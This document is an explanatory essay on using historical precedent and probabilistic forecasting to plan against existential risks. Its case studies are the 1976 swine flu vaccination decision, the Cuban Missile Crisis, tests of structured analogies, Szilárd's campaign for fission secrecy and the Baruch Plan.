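# Using historical precedent and forecasting together in planning against existential risk

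## What is involved in planning against a catastrophe that has never happened?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Possible sources include asteroid impacts, nuclear war, engineered pathogens and advanced AI. Humanity has never suffered such a catastrophe, so planners have only indirect evidence. Some of it comes from precedents, which are past events similar enough to a possible future event to be evidence about its causes, likelihood or effects. The rest comes from forecasts, in which people or AI systems estimate the probabilities of future events. Planners disagree about how far to trust each kind of evidence.

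### What makes a catastrophe existential

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Nick Bostrom sorted dangers by scope (how many people they affect) and intensity (how badly). A car theft is personal and endurable, and thinning of the ozone layer is global but still endurable. An existential risk is global and terminal, meaning that it would wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently cripple its prospects. Bostrom excluded a conventional world war, and even a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade, because humanity could eventually recover from them, though he added that endurable disasters can still be very serious. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *Working together to face humanity’s greatest threats*, likewise treat the loss of any chance of recovery as the key difference between existential and other global catastrophes.

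In the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, the US Congress defined "existential risk" more narrowly than Bostrom, reserving it for outcomes that would end in human extinction. As Pielke reports in *Global Existential Risks* (2024), Congress used "global catastrophic risk" for events that would significantly harm civilisation or set it back worldwide. A collapse from which the survivors never recovered would therefore be existential for Bostrom but not under the Act. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, argues that even Bostrom's definition is needlessly narrow and pushes mass suffering into a lesser category.

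No one can be sure in advance which catastrophes allow recovery. Beckstead (2015), in *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks*, looked at the worst cases on record. The Black Death killed an estimated 17 to 45 per cent of the world's population and the 1918 influenza 3 to 5 per cent, and neither seems to have stopped the progress of civilisation. But the Black Death struck before the rapid advances of the last few centuries, so it had less to disrupt. Beckstead guessed that the world would probably recover from an event that killed hundreds of millions of people. He also thought such an event much more likely than extinction for almost every hazard, with advanced AI as a possible exception. Even a small chance of permanent damage from the lesser catastrophe therefore matters a good deal. If it is fifty times as likely as extinction, and one in fifty such catastrophes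 permanently cripples humanity, the two add equally to existential risk.

### Why trial and error fails

People have learned to manage earthquakes, epidemics, car crashes and industrial accidents by correcting their mistakes after each one. Bostrom points out that nobody can do this with an existential catastrophe, so the preventive work has to come first and rest on foresight. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) cites the astronomer Carl Sagan's remark that nobody can verify an apocalyptic prediction by experiment, "at least not more than once".

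Success is hard to recognise too. If a century passes without an engineered plague, we could not tell from the record whether laboratory controls prevented one or none would have happened anyway.

### What a planner needs to know

A planner needs to know how likely each danger is, what would reduce it, and what to watch for. Likelihoods matter because the dangers compete for limited money and attention, but even exact probabilities would not show which policies work. A planner with a good policy also has to notice when circumstances change. This requires indicators, which are observable developments, named in advance, that would change a forecast or trigger a step in the plan.

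A health ministry preparing for a pandemic worse than any on record will rely mostly on case studies to find out what would reduce the danger. Each case study closely examines one past event to find out what caused what. The ministry's staff can ask whether the cities that closed schools early in 1918 had fewer deaths, or why hospitals ran short of staff. But they cannot tell from one pandemic how often pandemics occur. To estimate the likelihood, they need a count of past pandemics over a known period, or judgemental forecasts, which are probabilities that people or AI systems give after weighing evidence rather than by applying a single formula. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected such forecasts. US law also calls for expert estimates, as part of an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risk that the Secretary of Homeland Security must send Congress every ten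 years. To decide what to watch for, the ministry needs both case studies and forecasts. Historians can identify the signs that came early in past outbreaks, and forecasters can state how much each sign would change their probabilities.

The likelihood of a catastrophe can be very hard to estimate even when the danger has some history. Beard and colleagues, who reviewed 67 quantified claims about existential hazards, describe a dispute over experiments that make influenza viruses more dangerous. Lipsitch and Inglesby on one side, and Fouchier on the other, estimated the chance that such work would start a pandemic. Both sides broke the event into steps with some precedent, a laboratory-acquired infection and a failure of biosecurity, and multiplied the probabilities. Their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million. Because they used the same simple model, the gap came from their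 inputs, and so from how they read the past.

### Reference classes and base rates

A reference class is the set of past cases that a new case is assumed to belong to, and a base rate is how often an outcome has occurred within that set. The ministry could count all influenza pandemics, pandemics of any disease, or only those as deadly as the 1918 influenza. Each choice gives a different base rate, and the ministry has no automatic way to pick one. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

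Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, illustrate the reference class problem with a rodeo. Of the 1,000 people who attended, only 10 paid. Ten of those attending were Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three were Canadians, two of whom paid. The chance that Alfred, a Canadian former Boy Scout, failed to pay is 99 per cent if he is classed as a member of the crowd, 10 per cent if as a Scout and about 33 per cent if as a Canadian. The narrowest class, Canadian Scouts, contains only Alfred.

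Roth and Tolbert argue that the problem eases when someone makes predictions about thousands of people at once. If two statistical models disagree about many of them, an analyst can group those people into a new reference class, look at what happened to them, and show that at least one model is wrong. This does not work for a single case, so a planner asking about human extinction faces the same problem as someone asking about Alfred.

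### The outside view and the inside view

In *Beware the 'inside view'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes how he stumbled on the distinction. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a school textbook on judgement and decision making. After about a year, he asked each member how long a finished draft would take, and the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert replied that about 40 per cent had never finished and the rest had needed seven to ten years. Minutes earlier, the expert's own estimate had been in the same range as everyone else's. The book took eight years, and no school used it.

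The team had taken an inside view, predicting their case from its own particulars, such as the chapters already written. The expert's second answer was an outside view, a prediction from what happened in similar cases. Kahneman warns that its close match with the outcome was a fluke and proves nothing by itself. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) made the general argument, calling the two approaches "internal" and "external". *Timid choices and bold forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) used the term "inside view". A project finishes on time only if nothing goes wrong, and planners underestimate how many things can go wrong. If ten independent setbacks each have a 10 per cent chance of happening, the chance of at least one is about 65 per cent.

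Kahneman and Tversky did not want forecasters to throw away what they knew about the particular case. They proposed starting from the average of the reference class and moving towards the intuitive estimate only as far as past accuracy justifies:

prediction = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between earlier predictions and outcomes. Suppose a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, books of its type average 4,000, and ρ is 0.6. The corrected prediction is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000), or 8,800 copies. If the publisher had no predictive skill, ρ would be 0 and the corrected prediction would be the average.

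The formula needs a reference class with a known average and some record of how accurate past predictions have been. Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged that some problems have little of either, such as predicting when leukaemia would be cured or what the demand for nuclear energy would be in 2000. Existential risks belong in the same group.

### Two notions of probability, and Bayes' rule

A probability can mean how often something happens over many repetitions, or it can mean a degree of belief, which a person should be ready to justify and revise. Human extinction has never happened, so its observed frequency is zero, and most people who study it use degrees of belief instead. Bostrom gives the example of the first atomic test, which some of the scientists feared might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom counts it as a real risk at the time because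 people have to make decisions based on what they know.

In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek argues that a version of the reference class problem remains even if we treat probability as belief.

Bayes' rule governs how a degree of belief should change with evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

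new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if true ÷ probability of the evidence if false)

Suppose forecasters give a new outbreak a 10 per cent chance of becoming a pandemic, which is odds of 1 to 9. Sustained spread then appears in a second country. If this happens in 60 per cent of outbreaks that become pandemics and 10 per cent of those that do not, it is six times as likely in the first group. Multiplying the odds by six gives 6 to 9, a probability of 40 per cent.

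If the forecasters had started from 1 in 1,000, the same evidence would have raised their estimate to only about 0.6 per cent. With much more evidence, the difference between the two starting points would stop mattering. Beard and colleagues point out that evidence about existential risk is sparse, so the starting probability matters much more than it does in most of science.

### Checking forecasts

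Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If a forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain on each of 100 days and it rains on 70 of them, those forecasts are well calibrated. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, compared 85 rain forecasts with the weather and found that the forecaster was too sure, since it rained only about half the time when the stated chance was 80 per cent or more.

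Calibration alone is a weak test, since a forecaster can achieve it by repeating the base rate every day. Brier's score also measures how well the forecasts separate wet days from dry ones. The common modern version is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. A 70 per cent forecast of rain scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry. Brier's original version adds the same term for "no rain", which doubles the numbers. On that scale, ten actual forecasts scored 0.19, while forecasting the true base rate of 30 per cent every time would have scored 0.42.

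Weather forecasters get daily feedback on their predictions, and Kahneman and Tversky credited this feedback for the forecasters' good calibration. Other people do much worse. When asked for a range that should contain the right answer 98 per cent of the time, they typically miss on more than a quarter of questions.

Forecasters get no useful feedback on their estimates of extinction risk. If extinction happened, nobody would be left to compare the estimates, and a safe year does little to separate them. Two forecasters might put this year's chance of extinction at 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. If the year passes safely, both will have Brier scores of practically zero, although their estimates differ by a factor of a hundred.

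### The dispute over the past

Some hold that the past is the only tested guide, and Kahneman and Tversky gave an argument that supports this view. They conceded an objection to their own method, that a forecaster who stays close to the average for similar past cases will hardly ever predict something outside all previous experience. But they replied that a fallible forecaster can correctly predict a few exceptional outcomes only by wrongly predicting many others. Applied to existential risk, this means that most predictions of unprecedented catastrophe will be false alarms.

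Others hold that new technologies make the past misleading. Bostrom argued that there were probably no significant existential risks before the mid-twentieth century, apart from impacts from space, and that institutions and instincts formed by older disasters may therefore not fit the new ones. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh go further and write that humanity's previous survival is no longer a reason to expect its continued survival.

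Part of this disagreement is about how much harm errors do. Kahneman and Tversky thought extreme predictions too harmful "in most situations", and their leading example was book sales. A publisher who misses one best-seller can find another, but a planner who fails to foresee an extinction has no second chance and may sensibly accept many false alarms. But this doesn't settle which of countless improbable dangers deserve the effort. The other part of the disagreement is about reference classes, specifically whether a new technology is similar enough to earlier dangerous ones for their record to count.

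## How can causes and effects be drawn from past events?

Planners look for the cause of a past outcome because only a known cause gives them reason to expect the same outcome again. Historians and political scientists often have only one case or a handful, too few for statistics, so they trace the steps from a suspected cause to the outcome, ask what would have happened without that cause, and compare cases that differ in one respect. The US government's 1976 decision to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu can illustrate these methods, and it is a well-documented example of officials reasoning from a precedent.

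### The swine flu decision

In January 1976, recruits at Fort Dix, an Army camp in New Jersey, began falling ill with influenza. Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) report in *The Swine Flu Affair* that laboratories traced several cases to the strain then common in people but found swine flu in four others, including a man who had died. Investigators eventually counted 13 cases of swine flu and estimated that up to 500 recruits had caught the virus. They looked for person-to-person spread at other camps, elsewhere in New Jersey and abroad, and found none.

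Health officials had reason to think of 1918, because scientists believed that a virus of this kind had caused that year's pandemic, which had killed some 20 million people by 1970s estimates. Almost nobody under 50 would have had antibodies against such a virus. Leading experts also assumed that a pandemic followed whenever a virus with new surface proteins appeared in people. Edwin Kilbourne, a prominent influenza specialist, had just written that pandemics came every eleven years, citing those of 1946, 1957 and 1968.

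On 10 March a committee of outside experts met at the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal agency that handles epidemics. Neustadt and Fineberg found that most members privately put the chance of a pandemic somewhere between 2 and 20 per cent, but none argued for a figure aloud. David Sencer, the CDC's director, then called a pandemic "a strong possibility" in a memo that mentioned the link with 1918. On 15 March David Mathews, the cabinet secretary responsible for health, told the budget director as a certainty that the 1918 virus would return, and said that projections put American deaths at one million. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million and, according to Salon's *The last great swine flu epidemic* (2009), wrongly told the press that the Fort Dix virus was identical to the 1918 one.

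More than 40 million Americans received the vaccine, and the disease never reappeared. By early 1977 officials were withholding the remaining stocks because of the vaccine's link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, which often causes paralysis and is sometimes fatal.

### Tracing the steps

Political scientists would test whether the memory of 1918 caused the decision by looking for the steps between the two, a method called process tracing. If 1918 mattered, officials with influence should have brought it up before they decided, and it should have affected what they did. There is good evidence that they brought it up. Sencer put the 1918 pandemic second in his memorandum's list of facts. On the morning Mathews was due to meet Sencer, an official described the swine flu problem to Mathews's staff, and the meeting turned into an exchange of stories about 1918.

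Evidence of this kind supports a claim only to the extent that it would be less likely if the claim were false. Fairfield and Charman, in *Formal Bayesian process tracing*, treat Bayesian probability as the foundation of the method. Suppose a historian starts at even odds that 1918 shaped the decision. If it did, Sencer would almost certainly have mentioned 1918 in his memorandum (say 95 per cent). If it did not, he would probably have mentioned it anyway (say 80 per cent), because the 1918 virus was the new virus's most famous relative. The memorandum raises the odds only to about 1.2 to 1. The stories at the staff meeting are stronger evidence. If they had a 60 per cent chance of coming up when 1918 mattered and a 10 per cent chance when it did not, they raise the odds sixfold, to about 7 to 1.

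These numbers are invented, and multiplying them assumes that the second piece of evidence doesn't just repeat the first. Fairfield and Charman concede that formal analysis can be impractical beyond illustrative examples. Without doing the calculation, a historian can still ask how likely each document would be if a rival explanation were true.

Several influences besides the memory of the 1918 pandemic could explain the 1976 decision. Some committee members wanted to demonstrate the value of preventive medicine. Vaccine manufacturers needed to order eggs, which set a deadline two weeks away. Mathews thought that no administration could face voters after a pandemic and explain that it had considered the risk too small. Process tracing can show that the 1918 pandemic was one of the influences and how it affected the decision. It can't easily show how much each one contributed, and it doesn't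 show how often other governments would react in the same way.

### Asking what would have happened otherwise

Anyone who calls 1918 a cause implies that events would have gone differently without it. Mathews later said that any chance of another 1918 was enough for action if the government knew in time. His argument depended on the size of the feared loss, so if the Fort Dix virus had resembled the milder strain of 1957, he might have accepted the usual programme for the elderly and chronically ill. This can't be tested, and an imagined history becomes less reliable with every step away from the real one. That is a good reason to change one thing and follow the consequences only a short way.

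Some of these questions have fairly firm answers. Russell Alexander, a member of the committee, wanted to wait for more evidence before injecting anyone. If the government had made the vaccine and stored it instead, swine flu would almost certainly not have killed more people. Investigators could no longer find the virus by March, months before vaccinations began in the autumn, so the vaccine cannot explain why it stopped spreading. The programme also reached only about a fifth of the population. This does not mean the officials chose badly given what they knew in March, when swine flu might still have come back the next winter.

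### Comparing cases

If two cases were alike in every respect but one, and their outcomes differed, that one difference would be part of the cause. The nearest comparisons for 1976 are 1957 and 1968, when new influenza strains also appeared but the government did not set out to vaccinate everyone. Neither strain had been associated with 1918. But in 1968 doctors discovered the new strain too late for a mass campaign, and in 1957 doctors had less effective vaccines and lacked the injection guns needed for rapid vaccination. So comparing these years can't separate the effect of the memory of 1918 from the effects of these practical changes. Five possible causes, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and these three years cover three of them.

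The committee's own reasoning had a similar weakness. One member, Reuel Stallones, argued that every new strain so far had led to a pandemic. But doctors had noticed those strains largely because of the pandemics that followed. A strain that infected a few hundred people and died out could easily have gone unnoticed, and Neustadt and Fineberg accept that earlier human infections with swine flu may have gone unreported. The strain at Fort Dix then failed to cause a pandemic, which was enough to refute the rule that new strains always do, although a single case can't establish such a rule. The political scientist Alexander George called attempts to draw lessons from a single case dangerous.

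### Neustadt and May's procedure

Officials who reason from a precedent need a sound account of what happened last time, and they have to decide whether the same causes are at work now. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis* (2025) makes this point about people who compare concessions to Russia over Ukraine with the concessions to Hitler at Munich in 1938. They assume that the shared features will decide the outcome and that the differences, such as Nazi Germany's lack of nuclear weapons, don't matter much. They may be right, but people rarely defend this assumption.

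Richard Neustadt, a political scientist who had advised three presidents, and Ernest May, a historian, taught a Harvard course for officials on how to reason better from past events. Their book *Thinking in Time* (1986) grew out of the course. Donato's *A Framework for Foresight* (2024) describes their complaint that officials went straight to asking what should be done, with little thought about how the situation had arisen. Neustadt and May proposed a set of exercises short enough for staff to do in a crisis, and the swine flu decision is a good case to try them on.

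Officials begin by making separate lists of what they know, what is unclear and what they presume. In March 1976 they knew that the swine flu virus had passed between people at Fort Dix and had not turned up in people elsewhere, except in cases that pigs could explain. It was unclear whether the virus would return or how severe it would be, since laboratories could not measure virulence. They presumed that new strains always lead to pandemics. Listing this presumption might have led someone to ask how many cases supported it.

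The next exercise is for analogies. Officials write down the likenesses and differences between the past case and the present one, and May advised further discussion unless they could find at least three of each. The officials of 1976 could have filled in both columns from what they already knew:

| Likenesses between 1918 and 1976 | Differences |
|---|---|
| The viruses appeared to be related | The 1976 virus had not spread beyond one camp |
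| The virus passed from person to person | Antibiotics could now treat the bacterial pneumonia that killed many people in 1918 |
| Young adults were at risk | Swine flu had been mild when doctors last saw it spreading in people, in the 1920s |

All the similarities concern whether the virus could infect people, while two of the differences concern how many people it would kill. The table therefore gives some support to fears of a pandemic, but much less to Mathews's figure of a million deaths.

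Officials also trace the history of the issue by drawing up a timeline that goes back as far as is useful and asking who did what, when and why. Neustadt and May advised asking "What's the story?" before "What's the problem?" In their example of what can go wrong, US intelligence reported a Soviet brigade in Cuba in 1979, and politicians took it for a new provocation. *7 Ways You Can Use History Without Fucking Up* (2015), a reader's summary of their book, recounts how analysts then found that the troops had almost certainly been there since 1962, but the agencies had forgotten them. Opponents of an arms control treaty used the affair to discredit it, as The New York Review of Books describes, and President Carter eventually withdrew the treaty after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan.

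The next step is bets and odds, in which each person says how much they would stake on the expected outcome. This step brings forecasting into the procedure. An official who has compared 1976 with 1918 and says "one in ten" has made a judgemental forecast, and colleagues can ask for the reasons behind it.

Estimating the probability of each step separately could have exposed a very large disagreement on the vaccine committee. For 1918 to repeat itself, the virus had to spread and also prove as deadly as before. A member who gave a 2 per cent chance that it would spread, and a 2 per cent chance that it would be as deadly if it did, would have put the chance of a repeat at 1 in 2,500. A member who chose 20 per cent for each would have put it at 1 in 25. If a repeat killed one million people, as Mathews estimated, the expected number of deaths would be 400 on the low figures and 40,000 on the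 high ones. The members all agreed that the danger was "possible", which they could have done even if their estimates differed by a factor of a hundred.

The last exercise is named after Alexander. He had asked the committee at what point, in the progress of the disease and of its own preparations, it would stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and stockpile the vaccine instead. Neustadt and May generalized this to asking what new evidence would change your mind. An answer would have given the government indicators to watch for. For example, the committee could have agreed to start injections if swine flu spread in a second place among people who had no contact with pigs.

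Alexander got no answer, although the CDC's staff did have an argument against waiting. The vaccine took two weeks to give immunity, and in that time influenza could spread across a city, and across the country by air. One official involved also warned Sencer that if people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator, the public would conclude that the government had done nothing. The argument about speed was serious, but it too depended on a presumption, that a campaign could not vaccinate people faster than the virus spread. Vice President Rockefeller suggested asking the military whether it could vaccinate the country in two to four weeks, but nobody followed up.

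### The Cuban Missile Crisis

Neustadt and May's main example of history used well is from October 1962, when American surveillance photographs revealed Soviet missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy assembled a group of advisers known as ExComm, and some of them wanted to bomb the missile sites at once. Others objected that a surprise air strike would be like Japan's 1941 attack on Pearl Harbor. Advisers also brought up the Suez crisis of 1956 and the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948–49.

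Accounts differ on how ExComm used the Pearl Harbor comparison. Garzon (2023), in *Book Review of Thinking Time*, writes that ExComm soon dismissed both it and Suez. Donato writes that ExComm dropped Suez and Berlin but that Pearl Harbor helped to turn Kennedy against an early strike. The summary in *7 Ways You Can Use History Without Fucking Up* fits Donato's version better. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, thought the comparison worthless, and the argument that followed revealed real differences from 1941. But the United States would still be attacking without warning, as Japan had. The advisers kept this part of the comparison and could discard the rest.

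Kennedy and his advisers in ExComm also questioned their assumptions. When Kennedy remarked that the Soviet move was as dangerous as if the United States had started putting missiles in Turkey, his adviser McGeorge Bundy told him that it had already done so. Kennedy also tried to see the crisis from the position of the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The advisers considered the habits of Soviet institutions too. According to Garzon, they reasoned that the secretive Soviet military would not want Americans boarding its ships and would therefore accept a naval quarantine.

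The swine flu officials did much less of this, and lack of time does not explain why. They had about two weeks, while Kennedy's advisers argued for days with nuclear war as a possible result. Kennedy may have been more willing to stop and think because he had been through the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba the year before.

It is harder to show that scrutinizing analogies helped keep the peace. Khrushchev's choices mattered as much as Kennedy's, and Donato, who admires the method, calls it simplistic to credit the outcome to a sophisticated use of history. Neustadt and May picked the case knowing how it had ended, and careful advisers may sometimes fail while careless ones succeed. One early reviewer, Margaret Wyszomirski, complained that the book lacked systematic comparisons between its cases, which would be needed to find out whether care made success more likely.

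### Why some precedents come to mind

Leaders seldom search all of history for the closest match. According to the political scientist Robert Jervis, whose explanations Mumford (2015) summarizes in *Parallels, prescience and the past*, they tend to draw on events they experienced firsthand, events that marked their generation when it first became aware of politics, and their country's last war. Mumford adds widely known events, such as Munich. Anthony Eden had dealt with Hitler in the 1930s. As British prime minister during the Suez crisis in 1956, he wrote to President Eisenhower comparing the Egyptian leader, Nasser, to Hitler. Neustadt and May likewise found that people usually drew analogies from the past they remembered.

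Relying on vivid memories is a particular problem when planning for dangers that have never occurred. Officials can learn very little from a vivid memory about how often such events happen. Mathews's staff had heard family stories about the 1918 flu, but nobody tells stories about the new viruses that died out.

Yuen Foong Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992) is a detailed study of how such comparisons affect decisions. In 1965 President Johnson and his advisers had to choose between withdrawing from Vietnam and several levels of escalation. Khong argued that they used earlier wars to understand the situation, judge the stakes and estimate the chance of success. The Korean War was the most influential. It suggested that American troops could stop a communist takeover of the south, but also that too violent an attack on the north might bring in China. Johnson chose to send troops and to increase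 the bombing gradually. George Ball, a senior State Department official, preferred the comparison with France, which had lost its own war in Vietnam after its defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954. He pointed out that in Korea the United States had the backing of the United Nations and a more stable local government, but failed to persuade the others.

Khong used process tracing to argue that the comparison with Korea influenced the decision, rather than just helping advisers sell a policy they had already chosen. Officials made the same comparisons in private, where they had less need to win over the public, and the lessons of Korea fit the particular option Johnson chose, including its limits.

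The sceptic's reading may suit other cases better. Mumford argues that since 2001 politicians have increasingly chosen analogies to justify policies they favour for ideological reasons. The Strategist cites a 2025 study in which a historical analogy shifted public support for a foreign policy by about 7 per cent, which gives politicians an incentive to use them this way. A planner who reads that a government "learned from" some event should check whether the lesson came before the policy.

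### The historians' objection

Many historians distrust attempts to draw causal lessons from past events. Brands and Suri, in *Thinking about History and Foreign Policy*, quote the military historian Michael Howard, who held that the circumstances behind each experience could never recur exactly. They agree that the differences between two periods almost always matter more than the similarities. Their own example suggests that reading more history may not settle an argument. In 2009, as the US government debated whether to send more troops to Afghanistan, sceptics in the White House read a book on Vietnam that warned against gradual escalation. Officials in the Pentagon preferred another book on the same war, according to which the Army had learned to fight insurgents and might have saved the situation with more support at home.

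The usual reply is that officials will reason from history whatever historians think, so historians should help them do it well. Brands and Suri accept this, as did Neustadt and May. It is a good reason for historians to offer advice, but it does not show that careful analogies are accurate. An official could fill in every list and still misjudge which differences matter.

Howard's point also weakens narrow lessons less than broad ones. No later outbreak will repeat Fort Dix, but vaccines will still take time to produce immunity, and officials will still be tempted to leave out their doubts when they pass a warning up the hierarchy. A planner can look for these mechanisms in a new case without expecting everything else to happen again.

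### A test of structured analogies

Researchers can measure whether using analogies more carefully improves predictions. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, searched for earlier tests, found very little, and ran their own. In their method, an administrator writes a short, neutral description of a situation and recruits experts who may know of similar ones. Each expert describes as many analogies as possible, lists how they resemble and differ from the new situation, and rates their similarity from 0 to 10. The expert also matches each analogy's outcome to one of the possible outcomes of the new case. The administrator then uses the outcome of the highest-rated analogy as that expert's forecast, so the expert never has to make an overall prediction.

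Green and Armstrong used eight real conflicts and disguised most of them so that the experts would not recognise them. The conflicts included a hostile takeover, a nurses' pay dispute, and a standoff between two countries over the water behind a dam. For each conflict, the experts chose among three to six possible outcomes. Guessing at random would have been right 28 per cent of the time.

| Source of forecasts | Correct | Number of forecasts |
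|---|---|---|
| Experts using unaided judgement | 32% | 106 |
| Structured analogies, all experts | 46% | 97 |
| Structured analogies, experts with two or more analogies and direct experience of the closest | 60% | 23 |

Experts who could name only one analogy were right 38 per cent of the time, little better than those who had none, while those with two or more were right 56 per cent of the time. This fits George's warning about single cases. Neither years of experience in conflict management nor discussing the problem with colleagues improved accuracy. In 22 cases, an expert's own forecast contradicted their analogies. Only 25 per cent of those forecasts were right, while the mechanical rule was right 45 per cent of the time using the same analogies.

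The evidence is still thin, because there were only eight conflicts and the advantage of structured analogies came mostly from two of them. In the water dispute, 92 per cent of the structured forecasts were right, against 50 per cent of the unaided ones. In a pay dispute between sports players and team owners, the figures were 57 and 18 per cent. Without these two, the average advantage shrinks from 14 percentage points to about 5. In the nurses' dispute, the unaided experts did better. Green and Armstrong also did not assign experts to the two methods at random, and they counted people who could think of no analogy as unaided. The 60 per cent figure is especially uncertain because it is based on only 23 forecasts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 80 per cent.

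Role-playing did better still. When Green had students play the parties in a conflict, their decisions matched the real ones 62 per cent of the time, over 105 forecasts. Game theorists, who study strategic choices mathematically, were right about a third of the time, roughly the same as unaided experts. According to Wharton Magazine's *How to Decide U.S. Policy in Iran, North Korea, Egypt, Libya*, asking people only to think about the parties' roles does not improve accuracy. The benefit seems to come from having people respond to each other, which is hard for one person to simulate. If so, planners might learn more about a future missile crisis by acting it out than by looking for the closest precedent.

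Both methods predict what people will decide in a conflict, and in these tests the answer was always one of a few listed outcomes. They don't estimate how deadly an engineered virus would be. Structured analogies also did best with experts who had direct experience of the closest analogy, and no one has direct experience of human extinction. But many officials have taken part in arms negotiations or arguments over closing a border, and planners could use their experience to forecast decisions of those kinds.

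## What have earlier attempts to manage dangerous technologies taught planners?

People who plan for advanced AI and other new technologies often return to a few episodes in which scientists or governments foresaw a danger and tried to prevent it. In 1939, physicists tried to keep nuclear fission research from reaching Germany, and in 1946 the United States offered to put atomic energy under international control. In 1974, biologists paused some genetic engineering experiments until they could agree on safety rules. American experts also twice urged their government to win an arms race in which the other side was not competing. Each episode supports a narrower lesson than people usually draw from it.

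### Szilárd's campaign for secrecy

Leó Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If one neutron could make an atom release two, those two could make other atoms release four, and the energy would multiply. He patented the idea in 1934 and persuaded the British Admiralty to keep the patent secret. Katja Grace later studied his efforts for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation that wanted to know whether people can prepare for a dangerous technology years ahead. The historian Alex Wellerstein told her in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* that the patent achieved little. Szilárd had hoped it would get the authorities to fund research, but in 1934 nobody knew of a reaction that released the extra neutrons.

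At the end of 1938 scientists in Germany split the uranium atom. A chain reaction now looked possible if each split, or fission, released enough neutrons. In *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Spencer Weart reconstructed what happened next from private papers and interviews. In February 1939 Szilárd, by then in New York, wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris. He warned that physicists might have to stop publishing on the subject and promised to send a cable if his colleagues agreed. Two days later Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, also wrote to Joliot but did not mention secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and Joliot's group published its discovery that fission releases neutrons.

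Fermi thought secrecy absurd, but he accepted being outvoted and held back Columbia's results. By early April Szilárd and his friends had won over two leading British physicists, a research group in Washington and the editor of the main American physics journal, but Joliot refused. He and his colleagues disliked secrecy on principle, expected somebody else to publish first, and doubted that papers shared privately among four countries could be kept from Germany. As far as they knew, the plan came from two refugees with loose ties to Columbia. They had also read a mistaken news report that Americans had already announced the same discovery.

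On 22 April a French team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Physicists in Germany wrote to the education ministry and the War Office, and one in Britain decided to warn his government. Both countries then started official research programmes.

Szilárd tried again in 1940, after war had broken out. He withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor, and his colleagues withheld a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and was therefore suitable for slowing them down inside a reactor. German physicists measured the same quantity, got it wrong, and turned to a rare form of hydrogen that they could never get enough of. In June, Gregory Breit, who sat on a committee of the National Research Council, asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them.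 He told them he expected the papers to be published eventually, with their original dates, so that nobody would lose credit. Within weeks, and without government involvement, his committee controlled everything American physicists published on fission.

Both attempts had the same advocate and concerned the same science. Breit's committee may explain why the second succeeded, since it replaced personal telegrams with a single office that the journals respected and dealt with the fear of losing credit. The war may also explain it, because Germany was overrunning France at the time. Ernest Lawrence, a leading physicist at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed the scheme six months earlier. Nobody can tell from these two attempts whether the committee would have worked in peacetime.

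Secrecy may not have affected the war much. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015) on Szilárd, Grace concluded that he probably slowed the German bomb project, which was far behind anyway for unrelated reasons. His most famous act, the 1939 letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs, seems to have mattered less. It led to a small advisory committee. Wellerstein says the decisive push came in 1941, when scientists in Britain concluded that a bomb was feasible and a British emissary persuaded Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research.

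The usual lesson is that scientists can hold back dangerous knowledge if they act early and the journals help. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* similarly lists a small field, an obvious danger, and support from gatekeepers and respected scientists among the conditions that make such efforts more likely. In 1939 one unwilling laboratory was enough to defeat the plan, and AI research has many more participants and is largely public. The carbon measurement suggests a more limited use for secrecy, when a rival needs a particular result and might get it wrong.

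### The Baruch Plan

Many of the scientists who built the atomic bomb expected an arms race to follow. In March 1946, consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer drew up the Acheson–Lilienthal plan to prevent one. According to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), the consultants thought inspections alone would never be enough, so they proposed that a United Nations agency own all the uranium mines and carry out every nuclear activity with military uses. The agency would spread its plants among several countries so that no single state would be left holding them all if the agreement collapsed.

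President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch left mining to private companies and added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. He also proposed ending the Security Council veto in atomic matters. Under his plan, the Soviet Union would first have to open its resources to a survey, while the United States would keep making bombs and give them up only at the end. The Soviet delegate answered with a plan to destroy all atomic weapons within three months and keep the veto. That December, ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto.

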